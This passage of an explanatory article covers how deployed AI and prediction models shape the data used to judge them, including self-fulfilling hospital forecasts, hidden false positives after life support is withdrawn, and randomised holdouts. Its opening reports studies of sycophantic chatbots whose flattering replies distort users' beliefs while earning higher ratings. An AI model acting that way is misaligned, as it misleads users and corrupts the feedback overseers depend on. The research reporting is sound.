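Asking her about her old preferences might not help, since she may misremember them, as the writers did. Even a perfect record wouldn't show which preferences should count, because the chatbot may have manipulated her or she may have just learned what geography is like.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides evidence that the same replies can change both a person's judgement and the rating meant to check it. Sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, made people in a personal conflict more convinced that they were right, by 1.08 points on the study's scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points. Yet people rated these replies 0.38 points higher for quality and were more likely to say they would return to the AI. Someone who has become more certain they are right has a reason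 to rate the reply highly. People may also just enjoy agreement, which would raise the rating without any change of mind.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences, because people who wanted agreement may have sought it out and been pleased to get it.

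The researchers also looked for cases where the harm had apparently happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and most of these users continued to hold them. They found distorted actions in 0.018%, including chatbot-written messages that users sent and later regretted. The researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs of a distorted action, so these results don't show that people regret actions more than beliefs. They found no distorted value judgements, but their method could detect these only if the user recognized the harm in the same conversation, so it would have missed users who had fully adopted the chatbot's values.

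A second opinion helps only if it comes from somebody the system hasn't influenced. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay on systems that infer people's mental states, gives the example of a clinician whose agreement with the AI's classification is not an independent check because the clinician saw the classification first.

### Which traces survive

Evidence of influence sometimes survives, because organisations keep records for other reasons and AI systems seldom reach everyone at the same time or to the same degree.

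Treatment records can recover the 50% illness rate that disappeared from the retraining example. Suppose the hospital recorded whom it treated, and a clinical trial had already shown that treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points. Ansari and colleagues estimate a model's effect by multiplying the effect of treatment by the change in the share of patients treated after launch. In the example, that share rose from zero to 35.7%, so the score lowered the illness rate by 0.357 × 40, or 14.3 points. Adding 14.3 points to the current illness rate, which is also 35.7%, gives 50%. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected measures of accuracy stayed close to the true ones. The method is enough when the system affects patients only through a recorded treatment and the estimate of that treatment's effect is right for the patients who get it. If the estimate comes from ordinary records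 instead of a trial, nobody can fully test whether a hidden factor has biased it.

Without a known treatment effect, the hospital could look at the patients it didn't treat. In the example, their illness rate is still 50% because doctors choose whom to treat at random, but real doctors treat the patients who worry them most. Suppose half of the patients have an untreated risk of 70% and half 30%, and doctors can tell them apart but the score can't. If doctors treat the higher-risk patients first, the score settles at about 31% after repeated refits, and 41% of the untreated patients fall ill. The 41% is closer than the score to the true untreated risk of 50%, but it is still nine points too low. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore reject untreated patients as a substitute for people whose doctors never saw a score.

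*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a hospital can still use a biased comparison to validly test whether a model has deteriorated, if the bias stays constant over time. In the example, a rise from 41% to 45% among untreated patients would still reveal a change even though both figures were too low. The bias won't stay constant if doctors come to rely more on the score and less on their own judgement. The study's simulations examine how too much trust in a model can delay detection.

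Logs of what people saw and accepted are less useful when the outcome is an opinion. The 2023 writing experiment recorded every keystroke, so the researchers knew that participants wrote 63% of their sentences alone and accepted 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Such a log shows that a writer was exposed to the assistant's suggestions, but it doesn't record the opinion the writer would have held without them. The later experiments also found that ignoring the suggestions doesn't prove they had no effect. A log alone can establish whether the system influenced the outcome only when it shows that nobody saw or acted on the output before the outcome was known.

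Earlier data remain after retraining unless somebody deletes them. The hospital's archive still contains the earlier 50% figure, but the fall to 35.7% could also mean that the population has become healthier. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from outside changes, such as an ageing population, and developers can't tell them apart from the archive alone. The archive is enough when nothing else relevant has changed, but outside change is the usual reason for retraining a model, so the archive tends to be least reliable when developers need it.

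Measuring an unexposed group at the same two times largely solves this problem, as in the second autocomplete experiment. Another solution is to record people's own judgement immediately before they see the system's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. A workplace could measure the system's influence on each decision by keeping the same kind of record, but people's first answers would gradually stop being independent of the system. In the experiment, contact with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased.

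Uneven exposure can provide a comparison even after a nationwide launch. Scottish doctors, for example, need approval to see SPARRA scores, so an evaluator could compare practices with and without approval. But practices that apply may well be better organised or have sicker patients, and those differences could explain any difference in outcomes. The cut-off scores in Wisconsin's early warning system are more useful, because nearly identical pupils just above and just below a cut-off received different labels.

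## Hospital predictions that bring about the predicted death

Medicine is a good place to trace how a prediction can make itself come true, because hospitals record what a test or model predicted, what doctors did next and what happened to the patient. In the cases below, the prediction is usually that a patient will die or never wake up, and doctors respond by withholding or ending treatment. Some predictions come from AI or other statistical models, and others come from clinical tests, such as shining a light into a patient's eyes to see whether the pupils react. Errors of either kind can stay hidden, because a patient who might have recovered may die from the lack of treatment.

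### How harm can raise a model's measured accuracy

Developers often judge a medical prediction model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a model that ranks every survivor above every patient who died scores 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the forecast probabilities are right.

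In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse when doctors use it than under the previous treatment policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. Unlike the ordinary meaning of "self-fulfilling", this definition concerns only how well the model ranks patients. A self-fulfilling model can do good, but it can also be harmful.

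In the paper's main example, a cancer centre wants to spare patients near the end of life the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. It uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

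To illustrate what happens to the AUC, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it.

| Policy | Slow group: survivors | Fast group: survivors | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 60% | 0.60 |
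| Treat only slow tumours | 70 | 25 | 47.5% | 0.73 |

This model makes only two different forecasts, a better one for slow tumours and a worse one for fast tumours. In that case, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of deaths that had the worse one. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 120 patients survive, 70 of them with slow tumours, and 80 die, 50 of them with fast tumours. Under the new policy, 95 survive and 105 die. The two values are therefore

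AUC before = ½(70/120 + 50/80) ≈ 0.60

AUC after = ½(70/95 + 75/105) ≈ 0.73.

The model made the same forecasts throughout. Its AUC rose because 25 more people died, all of them in the group with the worse forecast.

A high AUC before launch wouldn't have protected these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never lowers a group's chance of survival and doctors reserve it for the group with the best outlook, the AUC cannot fall after launch, however well the model ranked patients beforehand. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The radiotherapy centre is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts this way. For example, prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

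### When a higher AUC means harm and when it means benefit

The same researchers work out every combination for a simplified hospital. Before the model's launch, its doctors treated either everyone or nobody. Afterwards they use the model to divide patients into two groups and treat only one, so treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if this change moves the two groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together.

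| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with the best outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre belongs in the top row. A hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack is an example for the bottom row. If the drug works, their risk falls closer to that of other patients, and the model becomes worse at telling the two groups apart.

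The table works only if the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the earlier policy treated either every patient or none. Real models use many features, and doctors seldom treat everybody or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore suggest using the table only to check a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper test. For a new model, they recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without it.

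### Why a model that stays calibrated has changed nothing

A check of calibration would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example. The centre fitted its model to records from a time when everyone received treatment, so the model forecast 50% survival for the fast group. After the launch, only 25% of that group survived. In general, when a new policy changes who receives a treatment, each group's survival changes by

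(change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on survival).

For the fast group, the share treated falls from 1 to 0, and treatment adds 0.25 to the chance of survival, so survival changes by −1 × 0.25 = −0.25. A model calibrated before launch stays calibrated only if this product is zero for every group. The product is zero if doctors treat the group as before or if the treatment doesn't affect the group's survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions.

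This is true of the predicted outcome but not necessarily of others. If the centre had stopped treating the slow group instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%. The model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't prolong their lives. In models with more features, harm and benefit could also cancel out among patients who share a score.

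The result also applies only if nobody has refitted the model. If the centre refits it after the launch, the forecast for the fast group becomes 25%, and the model is calibrated again at a stable point.

### Withdrawing life support hides false positives

The radiotherapy centre's records still include patients who survived despite a poor forecast. If doctors withdraw life support after a poor forecast, the records lose even those cases. Mertens and colleagues study this problem in people whose hearts doctors have restarted after a cardiac arrest, but who remain in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. Most deaths in this group after the first 24 hours follow the withdrawal of life support.

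Tests on a fictional patient, Hans, indicate severe brain damage. His doctors and family decide to end life support, and he dies. His death makes the tests look accurate whether the prediction was transformative (he would otherwise have recovered) or merely operative (it led to his death, but he would not have recovered anyway).

In this field, a positive test predicts a poor outcome, and a false positive is a positive result in someone who would recover. The false-positive rate is the share of patients with good outcomes who tested positive. Suppose 100 of 200 comatose patients would recover with continued treatment, and five of those 100 test positive. The test's true false-positive rate is 5%. If doctors withdraw life support from everyone who tests positive, those five patients die. The records then contain 95 recoveries, none after a positive test, so the measured rate is 0%.

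When a test wrongly predicts recovery, the error remains visible because treatment continues, and doctors and relatives see that the patient doesn't recover. Mertens and colleagues worry that this imbalance makes doctors more pessimistic over time, since they regularly see the results of excessive hope but never see the patients who would have recovered if treatment had continued. The straightforward way to check a prediction of a poor outcome is to continue treatment, but that may leave patients in a condition they would never have accepted. Doctors therefore often have good ethical reasons to act on the prediction, even though they then can't find out whether it was right.

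These hidden errors can distort the evaluation of newer tests, including AI systems. Suppose researchers are testing an AI system that reads brain waves, and they hide its output from the doctors. The doctors still rely on an older test, somatosensory evoked potentials, which checks whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7% for this test. When the older test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and the doctors end life support, the study will count the AI system as wrong if it correctly predicted recovery and as right if it made the same error.

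Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the new test's results from the treating doctors. Doctors who see a worrying result may withdraw treatment because of it, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the result. Withholding all results isn't always ethical, because a brain-wave recording used for prediction can also reveal seizures that need treatment. Mertens and colleagues recommend removing a patient from the study's data whenever research results have informed that patient's care.

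### When a model learns from deaths it helped to cause

Developers may later train a model on the same hospital records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model is trained on records from 2015 to 2020 and forecasts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose forecast is at least 10%, so this patient goes without it and dies, as do others with the same history. When the developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, the forecast for such patients falls to 0%.

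In the earlier example of a hospital that kept refitting its risk score, a low score led to less treatment and more illness, which pushed the next score back up. The ECMO model has no such correction, because withholding ECMO from patients with a low predicted chance of survival lowers their survival and so confirms the prediction. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers the treatment to these patients. A choice that was once correct can thus become a self-fulfilling prophecy as medicine advances, which *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) lists among four ways that machine learning can reproduce or worsen the problem.

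The 9% forecast may have been misleading even before the retraining. Suppose half of the earlier transplant patients received ECMO, and 18% of those who received it survived, while none of the others did. Average survival would be 9%, but a similar patient's chance with ECMO would be 18%, well above the cut-off. Balcarcel and colleagues, like Zezulka and Genin, recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment, ideally fitted to data from randomised trials.

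Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, looked for this bias in real prediction models. They studied 1,254 comatose patients at two American medical centres, 29% of whom woke up. One model assumed that every patient who died after the withdrawal of life support would not have woken. Another treated what would have happened to these patients as unknown, a technique called censoring. The first model was systematically more pessimistic about patients at higher risk of withdrawal, which suggests that ordinary training can build doctors' past decisions into a forecast. Censoring is only a partial remedy, because it assumes that patients whose life support ended would have woken as often as patients with similar records who stayed on it.

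Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn of the same danger if hospitals use AI to help judge when further treatment is pointless. They still think such systems could be ethical under certain conditions.

A model can also influence the information it receives about a patient who is still in hospital. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examines records from BEACON, a deployed AI model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The model relied partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests, a sign of how worried they are. A falling score could therefore mean only that the test results were old, but staff might think the patient was improving. If they then ordered fewer tests, the score could fall further. The paper raises the possibility of such an influence on staff but doesn't measure it.

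### Studying patients whose treatment continued

To count the hidden false positives, researchers need to know what would have happened to patients if treatment had continued. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists to estimate this. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 1,431 died without anyone learning whether they could have recovered. Most of these deaths followed the withdrawal of life support, and the rest followed organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Small groups from a panel of 38 specialists reviewed every case. In 64% of cases, at least one specialist thought the patient had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive, and in 16% all of them thought so. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did in about 1%.

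Nobody can check these estimates. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where early withdrawal of life support hides mistakes. The researchers also included 30 assessments of patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no specialist put the chance of recovery at 25% or lower. This shows that the panel could recognize promising cases, but it is weak evidence of how well they judged harder ones. Without such estimates, the data are consistent with a very wide range of conclusions. The share of patients with a good outcome was 26%, and it would have been 86% if everyone in the uncertain group had recovered.

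Patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. Doctors didn't withdraw life support from any of them in the first four weeks. A year after the arrest, 33 had a good outcome and 68 had a poor one, including 43 who had died.

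The predictors in this study were clinical tests, not AI models. Staff tested two brainstem reflexes by checking whether the pupils reacted to light and whether the patient blinked when something touched the eye. They also recorded brain waves (EEG) and evoked potentials, and measured the blood level of an enzyme released by damaged nerve cells. The table gives false positives as a share of patients with good outcomes who had the relevant tests, using each patient's last result in the period.

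| Sign of a poor outlook | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Absent brainstem reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Highly abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| Absent evoked potentials | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| Very high enzyme level | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
| Two or more of these signs | 1 of 30 | 0 of 33 |

In the first week, 24 patients lacked the reflexes, and five of them later had a good outcome. If doctors had ended life support for all 24, the sign would have seemed right in all 24 cases instead of 19. Repeating the tests helped. The one patient who recovered after showing two bad signs in the first week had none in the second. When Goetze and colleagues used the first reflex test from the two weeks rather than the last, the false-positive rate was 18% instead of 3%. They note that doctors often withdraw life support between three and ten days after the arrest, when a single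 bad sign is less reliable.

No patient with two or more bad signs by day 14 was a false positive, which is encouraging, but there were only 16 such patients. With no recoveries among 16 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance of recovery still extends to about 21%. The rule also identified only 16 of the 66 patients with poor outcomes who had enough tests. Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal was less of a problem, that also found no false positives for any recommended pair of signs. But Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors may treat patients less intensively if they expect them to do badly, even where law or custom discourages withdrawal.

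Excluding patients could also have hidden errors. The German researchers excluded 39 patients whose life support ended within four weeks, and those patients tended to have worse test results. Evoked potentials were absent in 48% of them, 7% of the included patients who did poorly, and none of the included patients who did well. A statistical model fitted to the included patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. This makes it less likely that doctors often gave up on patients with promising results. But the model assumes that bad results mean the same for excluded patients as for included ones, so it can't show that those results were right. If two of the 39 would have recovered despite having two bad signs, the false-positive rate at 14 days would be 2 of 35, or about 6%.

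The doctors and families of the patients who stayed in the study also knew the test results, which came from routine care. They could have ended life support after the fourth week or treated complications less vigorously. The researchers didn't systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment, so predictions may have contributed to some of the 43 deaths. Acting on a poor prediction could not have caused the five recoveries without reflexes, so they are firmer evidence than the zeros in the table, which may reflect recoveries that limiting treatment prevented.

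AI models need the same kind of check. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* describes neural networks that read five minutes of EEG and, twelve hours after a cardiac arrest, identified 58% of the patients who would have a poor outcome, with no false positives. The lack of false positives is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the patients with bad EEGs stayed on life support. Researchers could run such a network on stored recordings from patients whose treatment continued. Its output couldn't have affected their care, although the clinical tests still could have. Mertens and colleagues suggest working with hospitals in countries where life support is rarely withdrawn, but note that differences in intensive care make the results harder to compare.

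## Withholding the system from a random group

The German coma study could expose false predictions because doctors kept treating patients whose tests looked bad. An organisation can deliberately create similar evidence with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not receive the system or its output. The outcomes in that group are an estimate of what would have happened to everyone else without the system.

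### How a holdout works

Suppose the flagging system from the earlier example flags 1,000 pupils in a school district. The district first has to choose whether to randomise by pupil, by school or by term. If it chooses pupils, a computer picks 500 of the 1,000 at random, and teachers never see those pupils' flags. The district logs which teachers open the list and when, and in June it compares the two groups.

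If the flags help as much as in the earlier table, about 300 of the 500 pupils with visible flags will fail, compared with about 375 of the 500 with hidden flags. The estimated effect on the failure rate is 60% − 75%, or −15 percentage points. In the harmful case, only about 225 of the pupils with hidden flags would fail, and the estimated effect would be +15 points. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, such as how hard pupils work.

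The system still scores the pupils in the holdout, so the district can compare flagged pupils with holdout pupils who would have been flagged. A randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, made the same comparison among patients whose heart recordings an AI model rated high-risk. Of these patients, 0.2% died of cardiac causes if their doctors received an alert, compared with 2.4% in the control group. This was a secondary result, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in risk was wide, from 44% to 99%.

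Withholding a score is different from randomising what people do about it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. A hospital could randomly assign patients to a follow-up appointment or none, which would show how accurate the model is with and without an appointment. But this wouldn't show what the score contributes, because doctors would no longer use it to decide who gets an appointment.

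### Assignment and exposure

Some teachers will never open the list, and others will hear about a hidden flag from a colleague. Leaving out these cases and comparing only the pupils whose teachers acted with those whose teachers didn't can bias the result. A study of a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made this kind of comparison and found that deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts staff had confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates that study at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill, and both affect survival.

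The safer comparison keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. The difference between the groups is the effect of assignment:

effect of assignment = average outcome in the system group − average outcome in the holdout.

Suppose this effect is −12 points in the district, and teachers read 80% of the visible flags and none of the hidden ones. If an unread flag changes nothing, the whole 12 points must come from the 80% of pupils whose flags somebody read. The effect on them is therefore −12/0.8, or −15 points. In general,

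effect on the exposed = effect of assignment ÷ (share exposed in the system group − share exposed in the holdout).

If teachers also learned of 10% of the hidden flags, the effect would be −12/(0.8 − 0.1), or about −17 points. The estimate would then apply only to pupils whose teachers saw the flag because of the random assignment, not to those whose teachers would have learned of it anyway.

The formula assumes that assignment is random and affects outcomes only through exposure. The second assumption would fail if teachers who could see the flags also received special training. The formula also assumes that assignment to the system never makes anyone less likely to be exposed, and that one pupil's flag doesn't change another pupil's result (no interference). Estimating the effect of assignment itself requires fewer assumptions, and that effect is often more useful for deciding whether to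 keep a system, since some people will always ignore it.

### How many people a holdout needs

A holdout has to be large enough to distinguish an effect from chance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ is the expected rate with the system and p₀ the rate without it. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. To detect a change from 50% to 51%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.4999/0.0001, or about 39,000 people per group.

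Most organisations want to withhold the system from as few people as possible. If the group with the system is very large, chance hardly affects its average, so the p₁ term in the brackets drops out. The holdout then needs 7.84 × 0.25/0.0001, or about 19,600 people. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many. The holdout must also be four times as large if only half of the system group uses the system, because the effect of assignment is then half the effect on users.

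Some outcomes vary so much between people that even a large study can miss a modest effect. Facebook withheld adverts from a random 0.5% of its users in a nine-year experiment. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much users with and without adverts would need to be paid to give up Facebook. It found no significant difference among 53,166 participants. But the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least $3.18 a month, about 10% of the typical valuation of $31.95. Adverts could therefore have made Facebook slightly less valuable to users without the study detecting it.

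Randomising whole schools or clinics requires more people, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 200 people per clinic and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 3, so the 39,000 people per group become about 117,000.

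### Hospital warnings with and without a control group

CONCERN, a deployed hospital warning system, has been through such a trial. As Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains, the model uses how often and when nurses check on a patient, since nurses tend to watch more closely when they are worried. It gives the care team a new risk score every hour. In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or about one death fewer for every 250 patients.

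The trial measured the effect of introducing the system, not the accuracy of its scores. Deaths could also have fallen because the scores made staff more attentive to every patient on the unit. The reason for the drop hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system, but lower mortality alone can't validate the predictions.

Without a control group, the same question is much harder to answer. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports on a 2026 study of another warning system, the Epic Deterioration Index, at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality was 23.1% before the launch and 18.6% afterwards. Those figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but adjusting for patients' risk reduced the estimate to 18%. So part of the apparent benefit came from differences between the two groups of patients. The adjustment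 can't account for unrecorded differences or other improvements in care over the same period.

Trials with a control group are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found that only three measured what happened to care or patients after staff received the alerts, and only one of those was randomised. In that trial, at a single hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the control group.

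### How large a permanent holdout should be

A holdout can also supply data for retraining a risk score, so that the new version doesn't learn from the effects of the old one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare three strategies. Under the *no-update* strategy, a hospital keeps its original score, which becomes less accurate as the population changes. Under the *naive-update* strategy, it refits the score to patients whose doctors have already acted on it, which leads to the underestimates described earlier. Under the *holdout* strategy, it refits the score only to patients whose doctors never saw a score.

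A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate, but more people go without a score in the meantime. If N is the total number of people and n the number in the holdout, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The table treats the cost as the number of people who fall ill and uses numbers from one of the researchers' simulations, with 100,000 people, k₁ = 0.4 and k₂(n) = 0.2 + 10,000/n^1.2.

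| People in the holdout | Illness rate among people with a score | Total who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 56.4% | 55,600 |
| 27,300 (best size) | 24.7% | 28,900 |
| 60,000 | 21.8% | 32,700 |
| Everyone (no score in use) | – | 40,000 |

With only 5,000 people in the holdout, the model is so poor that using it is worse than having no score. A holdout of 60,000 does much less harm, even though it is more than twice the best size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise choosing a holdout that is slightly too large over one that is too small.

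They also applied the method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years and used synthetic data designed to resemble the original patients. The best holdout contained about 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 cases expected overall. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, gave a holdout of 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases. The exact size matters little near the optimum, since a difference of about 3,000 women in the holdout changed the expected total by only eight cases.

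Such a holdout may still be too small to measure whether the score helps. About 2% of the women in the example develop pre-eclampsia. By the sample-size formula, a holdout of 10,271 could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of all cases. A hospital that wants to both retrain its score and measure the score's effect needs to calculate the holdout size for each purpose and use the larger.

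Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, in large populations, the holdout strategy's advantage over the other two strategies grows with the population size, N. They measure each strategy's loss, meaning how much worse its results are than what doctors could achieve if they knew everyone's current risk exactly. With the best choice of holdout size and update frequency, the holdout strategy's total loss grows in proportion to N^(2/3), while under the other two strategies it grows at least in proportion to N. If the population becomes 1,000 times larger, the total loss under the holdout strategy becomes only 100 times larger, so the loss per person falls by 90%. To achieve this, the hospital has to make each holdout ten times larger and update the score ten times as often. The proof assumes that the true risks change gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes.

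### The ethical objection

Patients in a holdout go without information that might help them, mainly for the benefit of other people, and they may not know this is happening. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that asking for consent would probably bias the sample, because volunteers differ from other patients. But withholding a score without consent conflicts with a doctor's duty to be truthful and to act in each patient's interests.

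Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding a holdout also harms patients. If a hospital can't measure what happens without its score, it can't keep the score accurate, and its errors then affect every patient. A holdout limits the harm to a small group. They accept that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

Chislett and colleagues, two of whom also helped develop the holdout method, apply this reasoning to two real systems. They think a holdout could be defensible for SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because the predicted event may be months away and the score is only a small part of a family doctor's decision. For a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, they consider a holdout a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

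That verdict assumes that the alerts help. When a hospital first installs a system, nobody may know whether they do, as Chislett and colleagues acknowledge. The Thai researchers withheld sepsis alerts from a control group, and the CONCERN researchers withheld their warnings from half of a large trial. Now that CONCERN appears to reduce deaths, another trial that withheld it would be harder to justify. The launch is therefore usually the best time for a holdout, both ethically and statistically.

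### When the system affects the holdout

Random selection doesn't prevent the system from affecting people in the holdout. Suppose a school has 100 struggling pupils and 40 places for extra tuition. Of the pupils who get a place, 30% fail, compared with 80% of those who don't. Without the system's flags, teachers give 20 places to each half of the group, and 30 of the 50 pupils in each half fail. The school then shows teachers the flags for one randomly chosen half, and the teachers give all 40 places to those pupils. The other half, the holdout, now gets no places, and 40 of its pupils fail instead of 30.

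| | Tuition places | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils with visible flags | 40 | 20 |
| 50 pupils with hidden flags | 0 | 40 |
| All 100 pupils | 40 | 60 |

The system has only moved help from one group to the other, and 60 pupils fail in total, the same number as without the flags. Yet comparing the two groups suggests that the flags cut the failure rate by 40 percentage points, from 80% to 40%.

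Interference can also make an effect look too small. Since June 2016, Twitter, now X, has kept a random 1% of accounts on a timeline that shows the newest posts first, and compared them with a 4% sample whose timelines an algorithm personalises. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this holdout in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to study how far politicians' posts spread. Posts from some parties reached an audience three times as large on personalised timelines. But people in the holdout also saw posts that others had shared after seeing them on personalised timelines, so the researchers think their figures probably understate the algorithm's influence.

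Twitter's holdout avoids several common weaknesses. It began when the company introduced the personalised timeline, and new accounts enter the experiment at random when people create them. Users who switch off personalisation still count as part of the personalised group, so the comparison measures the effect of assignment. But Twitter used the results to improve the algorithm, so the system under test kept changing. Users in the holdout also saw personalised recommendations elsewhere on the site, such as in search results and notifications, so the comparison can't measure the combined effect of all of Twitter's algorithms.

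*Cluster randomisation* reduces interference by giving everyone in a school, clinic or region the same treatment. In the tuition example, a school with flags and a school without them would each have 60 failures, and the comparison would correctly show no effect. Clusters also help when doctors apply what they have learned from a score to patients without one. But the design works only if the influence stays within each cluster, and it leads to different standards of care in different places. A *stepped-wedge* trial is a variation that introduces the system in every cluster but randomises the order. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that used this design to test a score for emergency admissions.

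A *switch-back* design randomises time slots instead. A traffic app affects even drivers who don't use it, because they share the roads with those who do. Its developer could switch the recommendations on or off for a whole city in randomly chosen two-hour slots and compare average journey times. A traffic jam that forms in one slot may last into the next, so the analysis might leave out the first half-hour of each. The design suits effects that appear and fade quickly, so it wouldn't work for the school's flags, which teachers would still remember in the next slot.

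Short holdouts miss effects that build up slowly, such as a doctor's loss of skill after years of relying on a score. If a holdout begins after everyone has used the system, it measures the effect of taking the system away, which can differ from the effect of never having had it. People may keep the opinions and habits they acquired while using it, or struggle without a tool they have come to depend on.

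### When people refuse to work without the system

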